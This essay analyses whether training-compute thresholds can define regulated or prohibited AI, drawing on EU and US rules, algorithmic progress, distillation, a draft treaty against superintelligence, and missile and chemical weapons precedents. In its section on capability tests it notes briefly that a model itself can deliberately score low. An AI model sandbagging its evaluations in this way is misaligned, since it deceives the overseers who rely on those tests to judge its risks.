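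The entry also didn't quite achieve the aim stated in the introduction, because it compared operations instead of abilities. BIS noted that closed developers had secret methods that produced more capable models from the same computing. With C at 3 × 10²⁶, such a developer could use 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model better than any open one and export its weights without a license. Conversely, if an open model was excellent but took little computing to reproduce by published methods, C would stay below 10²⁶, and a weaker closed model above 10²⁶ would still need a license.

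Someone would also have had to calculate C, but the entry referred to "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks" without naming any. Companies could rely on guidance from the bureau or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask the bureau to classify a particular model.

The rule was also inconsistent about how much further a company could train an open model without making the result subject to control. The introduction set the limit at 2 × 10²⁵ operations and the entry set it at 2.5 × 10²⁵. Officials probably meant the second figure, because the entry also allowed 25 percent of C if that was higher, and 2.5 × 10²⁵ is 25 percent of 10²⁶.

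The moving threshold was never tested in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. The text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, and another law firm, Pillsbury, warned that companies relying on the announcement still ran some legal risk because the government has five years to bring a case. In February 2026 the bureau sent the White House a final rule that was meant to rescind parts of the old one, then withdrew it two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The old rule was formally repealed only by the November rule on rented chips, according to Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026).

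### More models above the threshold

Training compute for the largest models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, according to Heim and Koessler. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites a 350-million-fold increase over 13 years, which works out at about 4.5-fold a year. At four-fold growth, the largest training run goes from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ in

log(10) / log(4) ≈ 1.7 years.

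The number of models above the thresholds has risen. As of July 2024, one developer with a model available in the EU had officially reported exceeding 10²⁵ FLOP. Outside estimates also put GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and perhaps a handful of others above that level. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 such models worldwide. No developer had officially reported a model above 10²⁶ FLOP as of July 2024, but a year later Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4 had used about 5 × 10²⁶.

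*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. It also forecasts that more models will cross each threshold every year than the year before.

The Bureau of Industry and Security also expected fast growth. Its January 2025 rule let approved data-center companies in most countries install a limited amount of AI computing power, set about a year behind what officials thought the most advanced models would need. The limit for each company in each country was to rise eightfold, from the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027. Officials built this expected growth into the chip limits but kept the minimum for models fixed at 10²⁶.

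As computing gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold covers smaller developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips for 10²⁶ operations costs about $70 million, on an optimistic assumption about prices, and report that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the cost falls to about $7 million in seven years. Compute thresholds are attractive partly because they spare startups and universities, but they will spare fewer of them over time unless regulators raise the thresholds.

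### Less compute for the same ability

Better training methods have the opposite effect. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, compared more than 200 results on two standard tests of how well a model predicts text, from models published between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. On the central estimate, a tenfold reduction takes

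log₂(10) × 8 ≈ 27 months.

Suppose a developer trains the most capable model in the world with 10²⁶ operations. If the largest training runs keep growing fourfold a year and methods keep improving at the rate Ho and colleagues found, the next three years look like this:

| Years later | Largest training run | Compute needed to match the first model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 4 × 10²⁶ | 3.5 × 10²⁵ |
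| 2 | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10²⁷ | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |

After three years, a newcomer could reproduce the first model's abilities without exceeding even the European threshold. Because chips would also be cheaper, the cost would have fallen from $70 million to a little over $1 million. Meanwhile, far more models would exceed both thresholds. A regulator would have to lower the threshold to keep covering the same abilities, but raise it to keep covering the same number of developers.

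The halving time is uncertain, especially for smaller models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested the main innovations of 2012 to 2023 in small training runs and reviewed published results for others. Together these innovations explained less than a hundredfold gain in efficiency, whereas the estimate by Ho and colleagues implied a gain of about 22,000-fold. Most of the difference came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of compute, so small developers, who are the most likely to stay under a threshold, may have benefited much less than the average suggests.

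Recent progress may have been faster. In November 2026 the independent evaluator METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. It measured improvement over time, not per operation, so its result doesn't give a new halving time. But if much of the extra progress comes from better methods, the compute needed for a given ability will fall below a fixed threshold sooner than the table suggests.

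### Reinforcement learning, distillation and run-time computing

In January 2025 DeepSeek reported an experiment showing that a little extra training can greatly improve a model. Its researchers applied reinforcement learning to the V3 model, using a program that rewarded it for correct answers, mainly in mathematics and coding. The model learned to write out long chains of reasoning, and its score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. The extra training took only about 4 percent as much chip time as training V3 had.

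The score rose further, to 86.7 percent, when the model answered each question 64 times and the researchers took the most common answer. This run-time computing happens after training, and none of it counts toward any of the thresholds in the table of laws. Two companies can get quite different abilities from the same model because one uses far more computing on each answer.

Heim and Koessler had already cited estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, and suggested that regulators set the threshold about ten times lower as a safety margin. They doubted that such improvements would let a model skip several generations. DeepSeek's result doesn't refute that, since mathematics is unusually well suited to automatic rewards and larger models can use the same technique, but it does weaken their case for counting only pre-training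 compute. Reinforcement learning can also now make up a large share of training compute. When xAI introduced Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on answers from a stronger one, creates a different difficulty because it can improve performance with little additional training compute. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 examples prepared with its reasoning model R1, and the smaller model scored 72.6 percent on the same competition. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the same smaller model had reached only 47 percent. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them took about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a four-thousandth of the compute used in the smaller model's original training.

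A student model gets much of its ability from computing that someone else did to train its teacher, so the single training run is an outdated unit of control. The 2025 export rule addressed this. If more than 10 percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from one other model, the developer had to add the operations that produced the data. If the teacher's weights were unpublished, the developer also had to add the operations used to train the teacher. A student trained with 10²⁵ operations could therefore count as more than 2 × 10²⁶ if it had learned from a closed teacher trained with that many.

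The rule would have worked only if the developer knew how the teacher model was trained. A company that buys the teacher's answers over the internet usually doesn't know this, and one that collects them in breach of the seller's terms has little reason to report them. If a student model had several closed teachers, the rule counted only the largest. New York's legislature passed a simpler bill in June 2025, which covered a student of a large model if training the student cost more than $5 million.

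### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept most of these weaknesses and call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk." They write that training compute predicts how well a model fits its data, which predicts its abilities, which predict its risks, but that none of these links is perfect. If each link had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute with risk, the overall correlation would be only about 0.5 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

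Defenders of compute thresholds argue that a threshold can be useful without measuring danger. In their view, it should serve as a first filter that picks out a few models for closer examination, and tests of each model's abilities should then decide which precautions it needs. They add that a cruder measure should trigger duties that are cheaper to meet and easier to reverse. They point out that other regulators already work this way. The EU, for example, requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their risks to society, without assuming that every such platform is harmful.

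A filter has to work early and cheaply, which favors training compute over the alternatives. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but can test a model's abilities only once the model exists. Tests are also expensive, experts disagree about which ones to use, and a developer or the model itself can deliberately score low. "Effective compute", which adjusts training compute for better methods, has similar problems because the adjustment depends on a test.

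Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, calls the thresholds "shortsighted" in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relation between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly to support a fixed number, and that governments haven't justified the numbers they chose. In one of her examples, the smallest version of Llama 3 outperformed Falcon 180B, a large open model released a year earlier, in 2023. By the 6 × N × D formula, training Falcon took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations and training the small Llama took about 7 × 10²³, less than a fifth as many.

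Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misdescribes what existing laws do with their thresholds. They are right that a law requiring reports and tests needs less precision than one that bans models. But their defense works better for harmless models above the threshold than for dangerous ones below it. The developer of a harmless model does some paperwork and, in the EU, can ask for relief, but nobody has to examine the dangerous model. The European Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP, but California's law has no such provision for models below 10²⁶ FLOP.

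How much this matters depends on what the threshold is for. New abilities have mostly appeared first in the largest models, so a threshold that covers only those models can still give a government a year or two of warning about what smaller ones will be able to do. If the goal is instead to keep an ability from spreading, the warning is useful only if the government can take some other measure before the smaller models arrive.

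Compute thresholds are harder to apply to specialized models, even as an early warning. Biology tools, such as programs that predict protein shapes, take roughly a hundredth of the compute of general models and depend more on the quality of their data, so the executive order had a separate threshold of 10²³ operations. Heim and Koessler aren't sure that such a threshold makes sense, because there is little evidence on how these tools' abilities grow with compute, and many more organizations could afford to exceed it.

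In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California bill that used thresholds of 10²⁶ training operations and $100 million in training cost, objecting that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of experts for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called training compute the most attractive of the thresholds based on development cost, but said that for most purposes lawmakers should combine it with other measures, such as a model's risks and its use in practice. It also said lawmakers should be able to replace the measure as well as adjust the number. The law that California passed three months after the report kept the 10²⁶ threshold and added one for revenue, which gives some indication of a company's ability to comply but little of how dangerous its model is.

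All these thresholds also depend on honest reporting. Ansari notes that neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical way to check a developer's compute figure, or to find out whether the developer left out a training run or split one among several providers. Cloud records could help, but they don't cover chips that a developer owns.

The threshold in the EU's AI Act was still 10²⁵ operations in April 2026. Ansari cites one group of researchers who recommend raising it to 10²⁶ and reviewing it regularly afterward. That would fit the act's definition better, since a model at 10²⁵ no longer matches the most advanced ones. But it would also free a developer from the presumption if it used 5 × 10²⁵ operations and better methods to build a model as capable as those the act was written to cover.

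## Could a permanent numerical definition of prohibited AI hold?

So far, every government that has set a training-compute threshold has also had some way to change it. A definition of prohibited AI meant to last forever would give nobody that power. The argument that such a definition must fail has four premises:

1. The number is a proxy. Lawmakers want to prohibit dangerous systems, and they count operations or chips because they can't measure danger directly.
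2. How closely the number tracks the danger depends on technology, such as training methods, chip designs and what people can do with a finished model.
3. Nobody can foresee changes in technology well enough to write them into the text.
4. Nobody can correct a permanent text later.

If all four are true, the number will eventually permit systems that the drafters wanted to prohibit, or prohibit harmless ones, or both. How soon this happens depends on the margin the drafters left.

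Some numerical limits measure a danger directly instead of through a proxy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the American nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a draft treaty against AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. One of its precedents is a 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Kilotons measure explosive energy, so a 150-kiloton explosion is as destructive now as it was then, but its military value has changed. By the usual formula, a missile that lands half as far from a hardened silo can destroy it with an eighth of the yield, so better guidance made small warheads more useful. Training compute is further removed from danger than explosive energy is, because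 it measures the computation used to train a model, not what the model can do.

Using the results of Ho and colleagues, Scher and colleagues estimate that improvements in training methods cut the computing required threefold a year, and a text could lower its limit at that rate. But progress is uneven, and by their account the transformer alone cut the requirement 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of average progress. The trend also can't continue forever. Since 3⁵⁰ is about 7 × 10²³, a limit that began at 10²⁴ operations would be down to one or two operations after fifty years. A dangerous model must need some minimum amount of computing, and a limit just below that minimum would be permanent, but nobody knows what the minimum is. Today's models need far more data than a person does, which Scher and colleagues take as a sign that much more efficient methods exist.

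### A limit that has to fall

Most thresholds on export lists went up. Officials were protecting a lead over rivals, so a computer mattered less to them once much faster ones were on sale, and they also raised limits when buyers could get the same thing elsewhere. A worldwide ban would not protect anyone's lead, and if every country enforced it, there would be no outside supplier. The rise from 195 to 190,000 MTOPS is therefore good evidence that technology can overtake a numerical limit quickly, but we can't infer much from it about whether the limit in a ban would rise or fall.

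Some outside supply would remain, though. A country might refuse to join, and models from before the ban would still exist. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations as of mid-2025. Developers have published the weights of many of these, and nobody can take back the copies.

As methods improve, the limit in a ban would have to fall. Lowering a limit is politically harder than raising one, because it criminalizes work that was previously legal instead of freeing companies from a rule. Governments sometimes tighten limits, as the United States did for AI chips in 2023. But when American officials designed a moving threshold for model weights, they ruled out decreases for the sake of certainty.

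The draft agreement shows what such limits might look like, though Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses that need more study. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition intended to include nearly every country.

| Activity | Limit | Above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement | 10²³ operations | Prohibited |
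| Any training run | 10²² operations | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Keeping AI chips together | 16 Nvidia H100s or the equivalent | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

The prohibited level is about a third of the compute DeepSeek used to train V3, so it would rule out training that companies already do. It is set this low to leave a margin for better methods. Caps have been set below current practice before. For example, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the great powers scrap dozens of large warships.

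The chip limit is there to make secret training slow. Sixteen H100s running at half their top 8-bit speed perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second:

10²² / (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 633,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

10²⁴ / (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 2 years.

An owner of 16 undeclared chips could thus pass the approval level in about a week but would need two years to reach the prohibited one. That works only while methods stand still. If they improve threefold a year, the chip limit has to fall from 16 H100s to one in

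log(16) / log(3) ≈ 2.5 years.

Scher and colleagues already expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find. The limit would soon reach ordinary consumers. Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card performs about 6.6 × 10²¹ operations in a year at half its top 16-bit speed. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, that card could handle a year-long run for an ability that now takes 10²⁴ operations in under five years, provided it had enough memory. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

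### Banning the research

A ban could try to stop the improvement instead of repeatedly revising its definition to keep up. The draft agreement restricts research on methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, and on ways to spread training over many small sites. It also restricts work on faster or more efficient AI chips and on better ways to make them. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal if it didn't advance general abilities.

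Suppose the drafters set the limit at a tenth of what a dangerous model needs today. If methods improve by a factor of g each year, this margin lasts log(10) / log(g) years.

| Yearly improvement | Years until the margin is gone |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 |
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 |
| 1.2-fold | 12.6 |
| 1.05-fold | 47 |

A ban that held progress to 5 percent a year could make a fixed number last for decades. This is the best reply to the argument from export lists, whose drafters could not stop computers from getting faster. It still wouldn't make the number permanent, and another advance as large as the transformer would use up most of the margin at once.

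Enforcing the ban would mean watching people as well as machines. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom a few hundred may be critical. About 70,000 people attend the main conferences, and around a million work at the relevant hardware companies. Under the draft, each country would punish prohibited research. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organizations. Training runs above 10²² operations could use only methods on an approved list.

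Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they cite precedents. Since 1946, American law has treated information about making nuclear weapons as secret by default, whoever produces it. In 1994 governments set up a center to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work. They also cite the arms rules that restricted cryptography until 1996, though this example seems to count against them, since strong encryption spread anyway. The nuclear cases also differ from AI, because a bomb designer needs plutonium or enriched uranium, while someone with an idea for a better training method can try it on a small scale with ordinary hardware. Scher and colleagues accept that a few researchers with commonly available hardware might go unnoticed, especially if they worked on a different approach to AI.

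The plan also assumes that humans do the research. As of August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that running existing models wouldn't obviously do much to advance the field, so inspectors could concentrate on training. But if METR is right that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research, a ban that began now would also have to control what people ask finished models to do. Scher and colleagues consider that much harder to verify than whether somebody is training a new model.

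The equipment for checking isn't ready either. Ansari rates twenty ways of governing AI through hardware and finds that those a treaty needs most, such as counters built into chips to record operations, are the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such counters and another four years to get them into enough chips. Meanwhile, chipmaking may spread to more companies and countries, making it harder to require the counters everywhere. Until the counters exist, the draft relies on inspectors at data centers and on switching off chips that nobody can check.

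### The missile line

A few export limits have lasted much longer than the ones on computers. In April 1987, seven governments announced the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an informal agreement that now has 35 members. Its strictest category covers rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometers. Members should normally refuse to export these. The same figures appear in the MTCR (2017) handbook and are still in force.

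According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*, the regime's founders took 500 kilograms as the minimum weight of a first-generation nuclear warhead and 300 kilometers as the shortest useful range for a strategic strike. Experienced nuclear powers build lighter warheads, but the 500-kilogram threshold is based on a country's first warhead, and a country building its first today faces much the same physics as in 1987.

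The line therefore doesn't depend on what counts as advanced. NASA's *MTCR Scope*, a briefing slide, notes that the MTCR covers the capability whatever the vehicle is called, and includes old and low technology. Germany's V-2 rocket of 1944 carried about a tonne for 320 kilometers, so it would still be in the strictest category, while no computer from 1944 would come near a modern limit for computers.

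Export limits on satellite-navigation receivers have a similar basis. In the 1990s they covered receivers that worked both above 60,000 feet (about 18 kilometers) and at more than 1,000 knots, or 515 meters per second. Ignoring air resistance, a missile's greatest range is about v²/g, where v is its speed when the engine stops and g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 meters per second squared:

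515² / 9.81 ≈ 27 kilometers

√(300,000 × 9.81) ≈ 1,700 meters per second.

A missile that stays below 515 meters per second can fly only about 27 kilometers, and one that flies 300 kilometers must go more than three times as fast. Better electronics don't change the relation between speed and range. The missile regime's list now has a single limit of 600 meters per second for receivers designed for airborne use, which corresponds to a range of about 37 kilometers.

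But a control can weaken even when its number keeps its meaning. Programmers have published navigation receivers that run as software on ordinary computers, with no built-in speed limit. Some manufacturers misapplied the old rule and made their receivers switch off when either limit was exceeded, rather than both, so slow weather balloons at 30 kilometers lost their position. And a cruise missile that flies below the speed of sound never reaches the speed limit.

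The 500-kilogram limit also led to missiles designed to stay under it. The export version of Russia's Iskander missile carries 480 kilograms for 280 kilometers, just under both limits, much as Nvidia's H20 stayed just under a TPP of 2,400. From January 1993 the members also wanted to stop missiles for chemical and biological weapons, which can be much lighter than a nuclear warhead. The Arms Control Association notes that this required a harder and more subjective judgment about what the buyer intended.

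Drones created the biggest difficulty. The American MQ-9 Reaper, a slow propeller-driven aircraft, falls into the same category as a ballistic missile. Christopher Ford, then an assistant secretary of state, argued that such drones pose no comparable nuclear threat and that the rule gave the market to less careful sellers outside the regime. In *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (2020), he objects to fixed technological parameters in general, arguing that even wise drafters can't keep them from becoming outdated.

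In March 2018 the United States proposed that the Missile Technology Control Regime treat drones, other than cruise missiles, more leniently if their top speed was below 800 kilometers per hour. Changing the list requires consensus, and after more than two years of meetings some members wouldn't agree. So in July 2020 the United States reinterpreted the text. The guidelines set a "strong presumption" against exporting drones that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometers, and Christopher Ford of the State Department argued that a government can overcome a presumption. Those thresholds stayed in the text, but American officials applied a speed limit that the regime had never adopted.

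The Biden administration kept that policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). On 15 September 2025 the State Department went further, announcing that it would review drone exports much as it reviews fighter aircraft. Reuters (2025) reported that this would let the United States sidestep the regime and sell more than 100 Reapers to Saudi Arabia. Officials gave both technical and commercial reasons. The State Department told Congress that controls had to keep pace with technical change, and an official quoted in Kuramitsu's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (2025) wanted America to be "the premier drone provider" ahead of Turkey and China.

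Relaxing the rule carries risks even if Ford was right about the Reaper. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that an exception for drones could make it easier to justify one for missiles with conventional warheads, since armies increasingly use those too. Some experts also worry that a buyer could turn a drone into a cruise missile, though the Congressional Research Service cites two RAND studies that play down this risk.

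China, which is not a member, has its own drone thresholds and revised them in October 2026. Chen (2026) reports in *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* that China tightened controls on some riskier items and eased procedures for products now common in civilian use.

The missile line has lasted in good part because it is based on physics. A ballistic missile still has to carry a heavy load a long way, so the figures describe ballistic missiles as well as they ever did. They fit drones badly because many drones can now carry the same load the same distance for other purposes. By contrast, in September 2025 the United States dropped a control on technology that protects navigation receivers from jamming and false signals. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports that officials thought the technology no longer gave a critical military or intelligence advantage, which is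 a judgment about a lead over others rather than a physical requirement.

AI has no obvious counterpart to the missile thresholds of 500 kilograms and 300 kilometers. The draft agreement defines superintelligence by its effect, as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. That wording wouldn't go out of date, but nobody can safely test a system against it. The draft therefore has to use training compute for the part that inspectors can check, and compute has no fixed relation to what a model can do.

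### Scheduled revision and automatic formulas

Heim and Koessler distinguish two ways to keep a compute threshold current. Regulators can revise a fixed value, or the value can change automatically according to a rule. The American executive order and the EU's AI Act both used a fixed value. Heim and Koessler recommended reviewing the American threshold at least every couple of months.

Frequent reviews help only if officials ask the right question. When they reviewed computer limits, they mostly asked what manufacturers would soon be selling. For a ban, they would need to ask how much compute a particular dangerous ability now requires. Better methods reduce that amount, but Heim and Koessler point out that the rate of this reduction is only the fastest rate at which a threshold might need to fall. Officials would have reason to lower the threshold more slowly, or even raise it, if society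 got better at defending itself or researchers learned that models they had feared were harmless.

A formula would remove the need to negotiate the threshold. One example from Heim and Koessler sets it at a tenth of the compute used to train the largest model so far. That could suit a law that tracks the most advanced models, but a ban would prevent larger models from being trained, so the threshold would stop rising. With Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold would stay at 5 × 10²⁵ or more, at least fifty times the draft agreement's limit. GAO's index proposals for computers and the 2025 rule on model weights also tied the limit to what was already available, not to a level of danger.

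Alternatively, the text could divide the limit by three every year. Starting at 10²⁴, the prohibited level would fall below 10²² in just over four years, and work that the draft now leaves unsupervised would become a crime. If the research ban succeeded, most of that tightening would be pointless. If research went faster than expected, the limit would fall too slowly. A better formula would use the measured improvement in methods, but measuring it requires someone to test what models can do.

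### Tests of ability

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, and limit compute instead only because nobody can reliably predict a new model's abilities before training. Testing after training is too late for a ban, because the prohibited model already exists and somebody can copy it. A developer could pause training at intervals to test the model, which would help with abilities that develop gradually but less with those that appear suddenly.

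Tests are also better at finding an ability than at ruling one out. Heim and Koessler note that small changes in a question's wording can greatly change the result. With better prompting, a model may pass a test next year that it failed this year, without further training.

Even a perfect test of a model's abilities would not permanently measure how dangerous the model is. Suppose a treaty prohibited any model that could find serious flaws in power station software. If engineers later used such models to repair the flaws before attackers could exploit them, the ability might become mostly protective. The treaty would then ban a useful tool, even though its test still measured what the drafters intended.

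Under the draft agreement, officials would test models that developers had trained legally and use the results to revise the compute limits. This is a better use of tests than putting a pass mark in the treaty. The tests could reveal slow progress in methods before it became dangerous, but they would reveal little about a secret discovery or how a much larger model would behave.

### A ban by purpose

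*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier proposal for a worldwide moratorium, borrowed some principles from the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, the best-known example of a permanent ban that doesn't depend on a number. The convention treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against poisons, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. A waterworks can therefore hold chlorine legally, although the convention bans using the same chemical in a shell.

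The convention also has lists of chemicals, some with quantities attached, but these mainly determine what governments must declare and what inspectors may check. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent that was not on any of the lists. The convention's definition already covered it because of what they used it for, so prohibiting it required no amendment. Members added Novichok agents to the lists in 2019, effective June 2020, which brought them under the inspection rules.

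Scher and colleagues point out that the convention makes technical changes easier to approve than amendments, and suggest similar language for AI. A single state can block an amendment, but members can adopt a technical change over a state's objection by a two-thirds vote.

A purpose test would suit AI less well than chemical weapons. Somebody who fills a shell with nerve agent knows what it is for, but a company may train a general-purpose model with no harmful aim and end up with a dangerous one. Scher and colleagues raise this point about a treaty on blinding lasers, which prohibits weapons "specifically designed" to blind people. That wording doesn't cover accidents, and they want to prevent superintelligence even if developers create it by mistake.

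Definitions based on purpose also leave room for argument. The Chemical Weapons Convention permits some chemicals for law enforcement. In 2002, Russian forces pumped an anesthetic gas into a Moscow theater to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. Governments argued for years about whether the law enforcement exception covered such drugs. A treaty that allowed large training runs for medicine or safety research would lead to similar disputes, and a general-purpose model trained for medical work might be just as capable at other tasks.

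The requirement that types and quantities fit the purpose suggests a more modest role for numbers. A laboratory doesn't need 10²⁶ operations to make a spam filter, so using that many would cast doubt on its claim to be making one. The draft agreement already works partly like this. If a developer exceeds the limits without permission, the parties assume that it was trying to build superintelligence, whatever it claims. Exceeding the number is then evidence of a violation, and the permanent part of the text is the ban on superintelligence. An outdated number would weaken enforcement without changing what was illegal. But developers below the limits would have little reason to fear inspectors, who would have to judge intent, which export officials adopted numbers to avoid doing.

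### Who could change the limits

The draft agreement has no end date, but its numerical limits can change at any time. Changes would be proposed by a technical body overseen by an Executive Council, which at first would include only the United States and China. Either country could veto a change. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. All members would meet every three years to review the agreement.

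The consensus requirement is meant to protect the limits from pressure to loosen them, but it also makes them hard to tighten, which is the change a ban is more likely to need. Suppose researchers discover a method that cuts the necessary compute tenfold. The head of the technical body could lower the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ that afternoon. Either power could restore the old limit a month later by refusing to agree, even though everyone now knew about the new method. Russia's veto in the Wassenaar Arrangement works the same way, except that here the old limit would become more dangerous with time.

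The council could instead let emergency cuts stand until both countries voted to reverse them. That would remove the deadlock but give a few officials much more power, since one mistaken or overcautious decision could outlaw an industry indefinitely. Their authority would also extend beyond numbers, because the technical body could redefine restricted research, and the authors expect that the definition might have to include approaches to AI outside machine learning. The contraband lists of the two world wars grew in a similar way.

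Agreement between the two powers is also a risk, because their consent alone would put an amendment into force and other members could only make recommendations. The United States and China might raise the limit because both wanted a stronger model for their armed forces, or because their companies had persuaded them that the danger had passed, much as manufacturers' forecasts helped persuade American officials to raise the computer limit in 2002. Adding members with vetoes to the council would make such a bargain harder to reach, but any of them could also block a necessary cut.

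Even if no one could amend a permanent definition, governments could still reinterpret it. The members of the Missile Technology Control Regime never agreed to exempt drones, but the United States went ahead without their agreement by deciding to treat the Reaper like a fighter jet.
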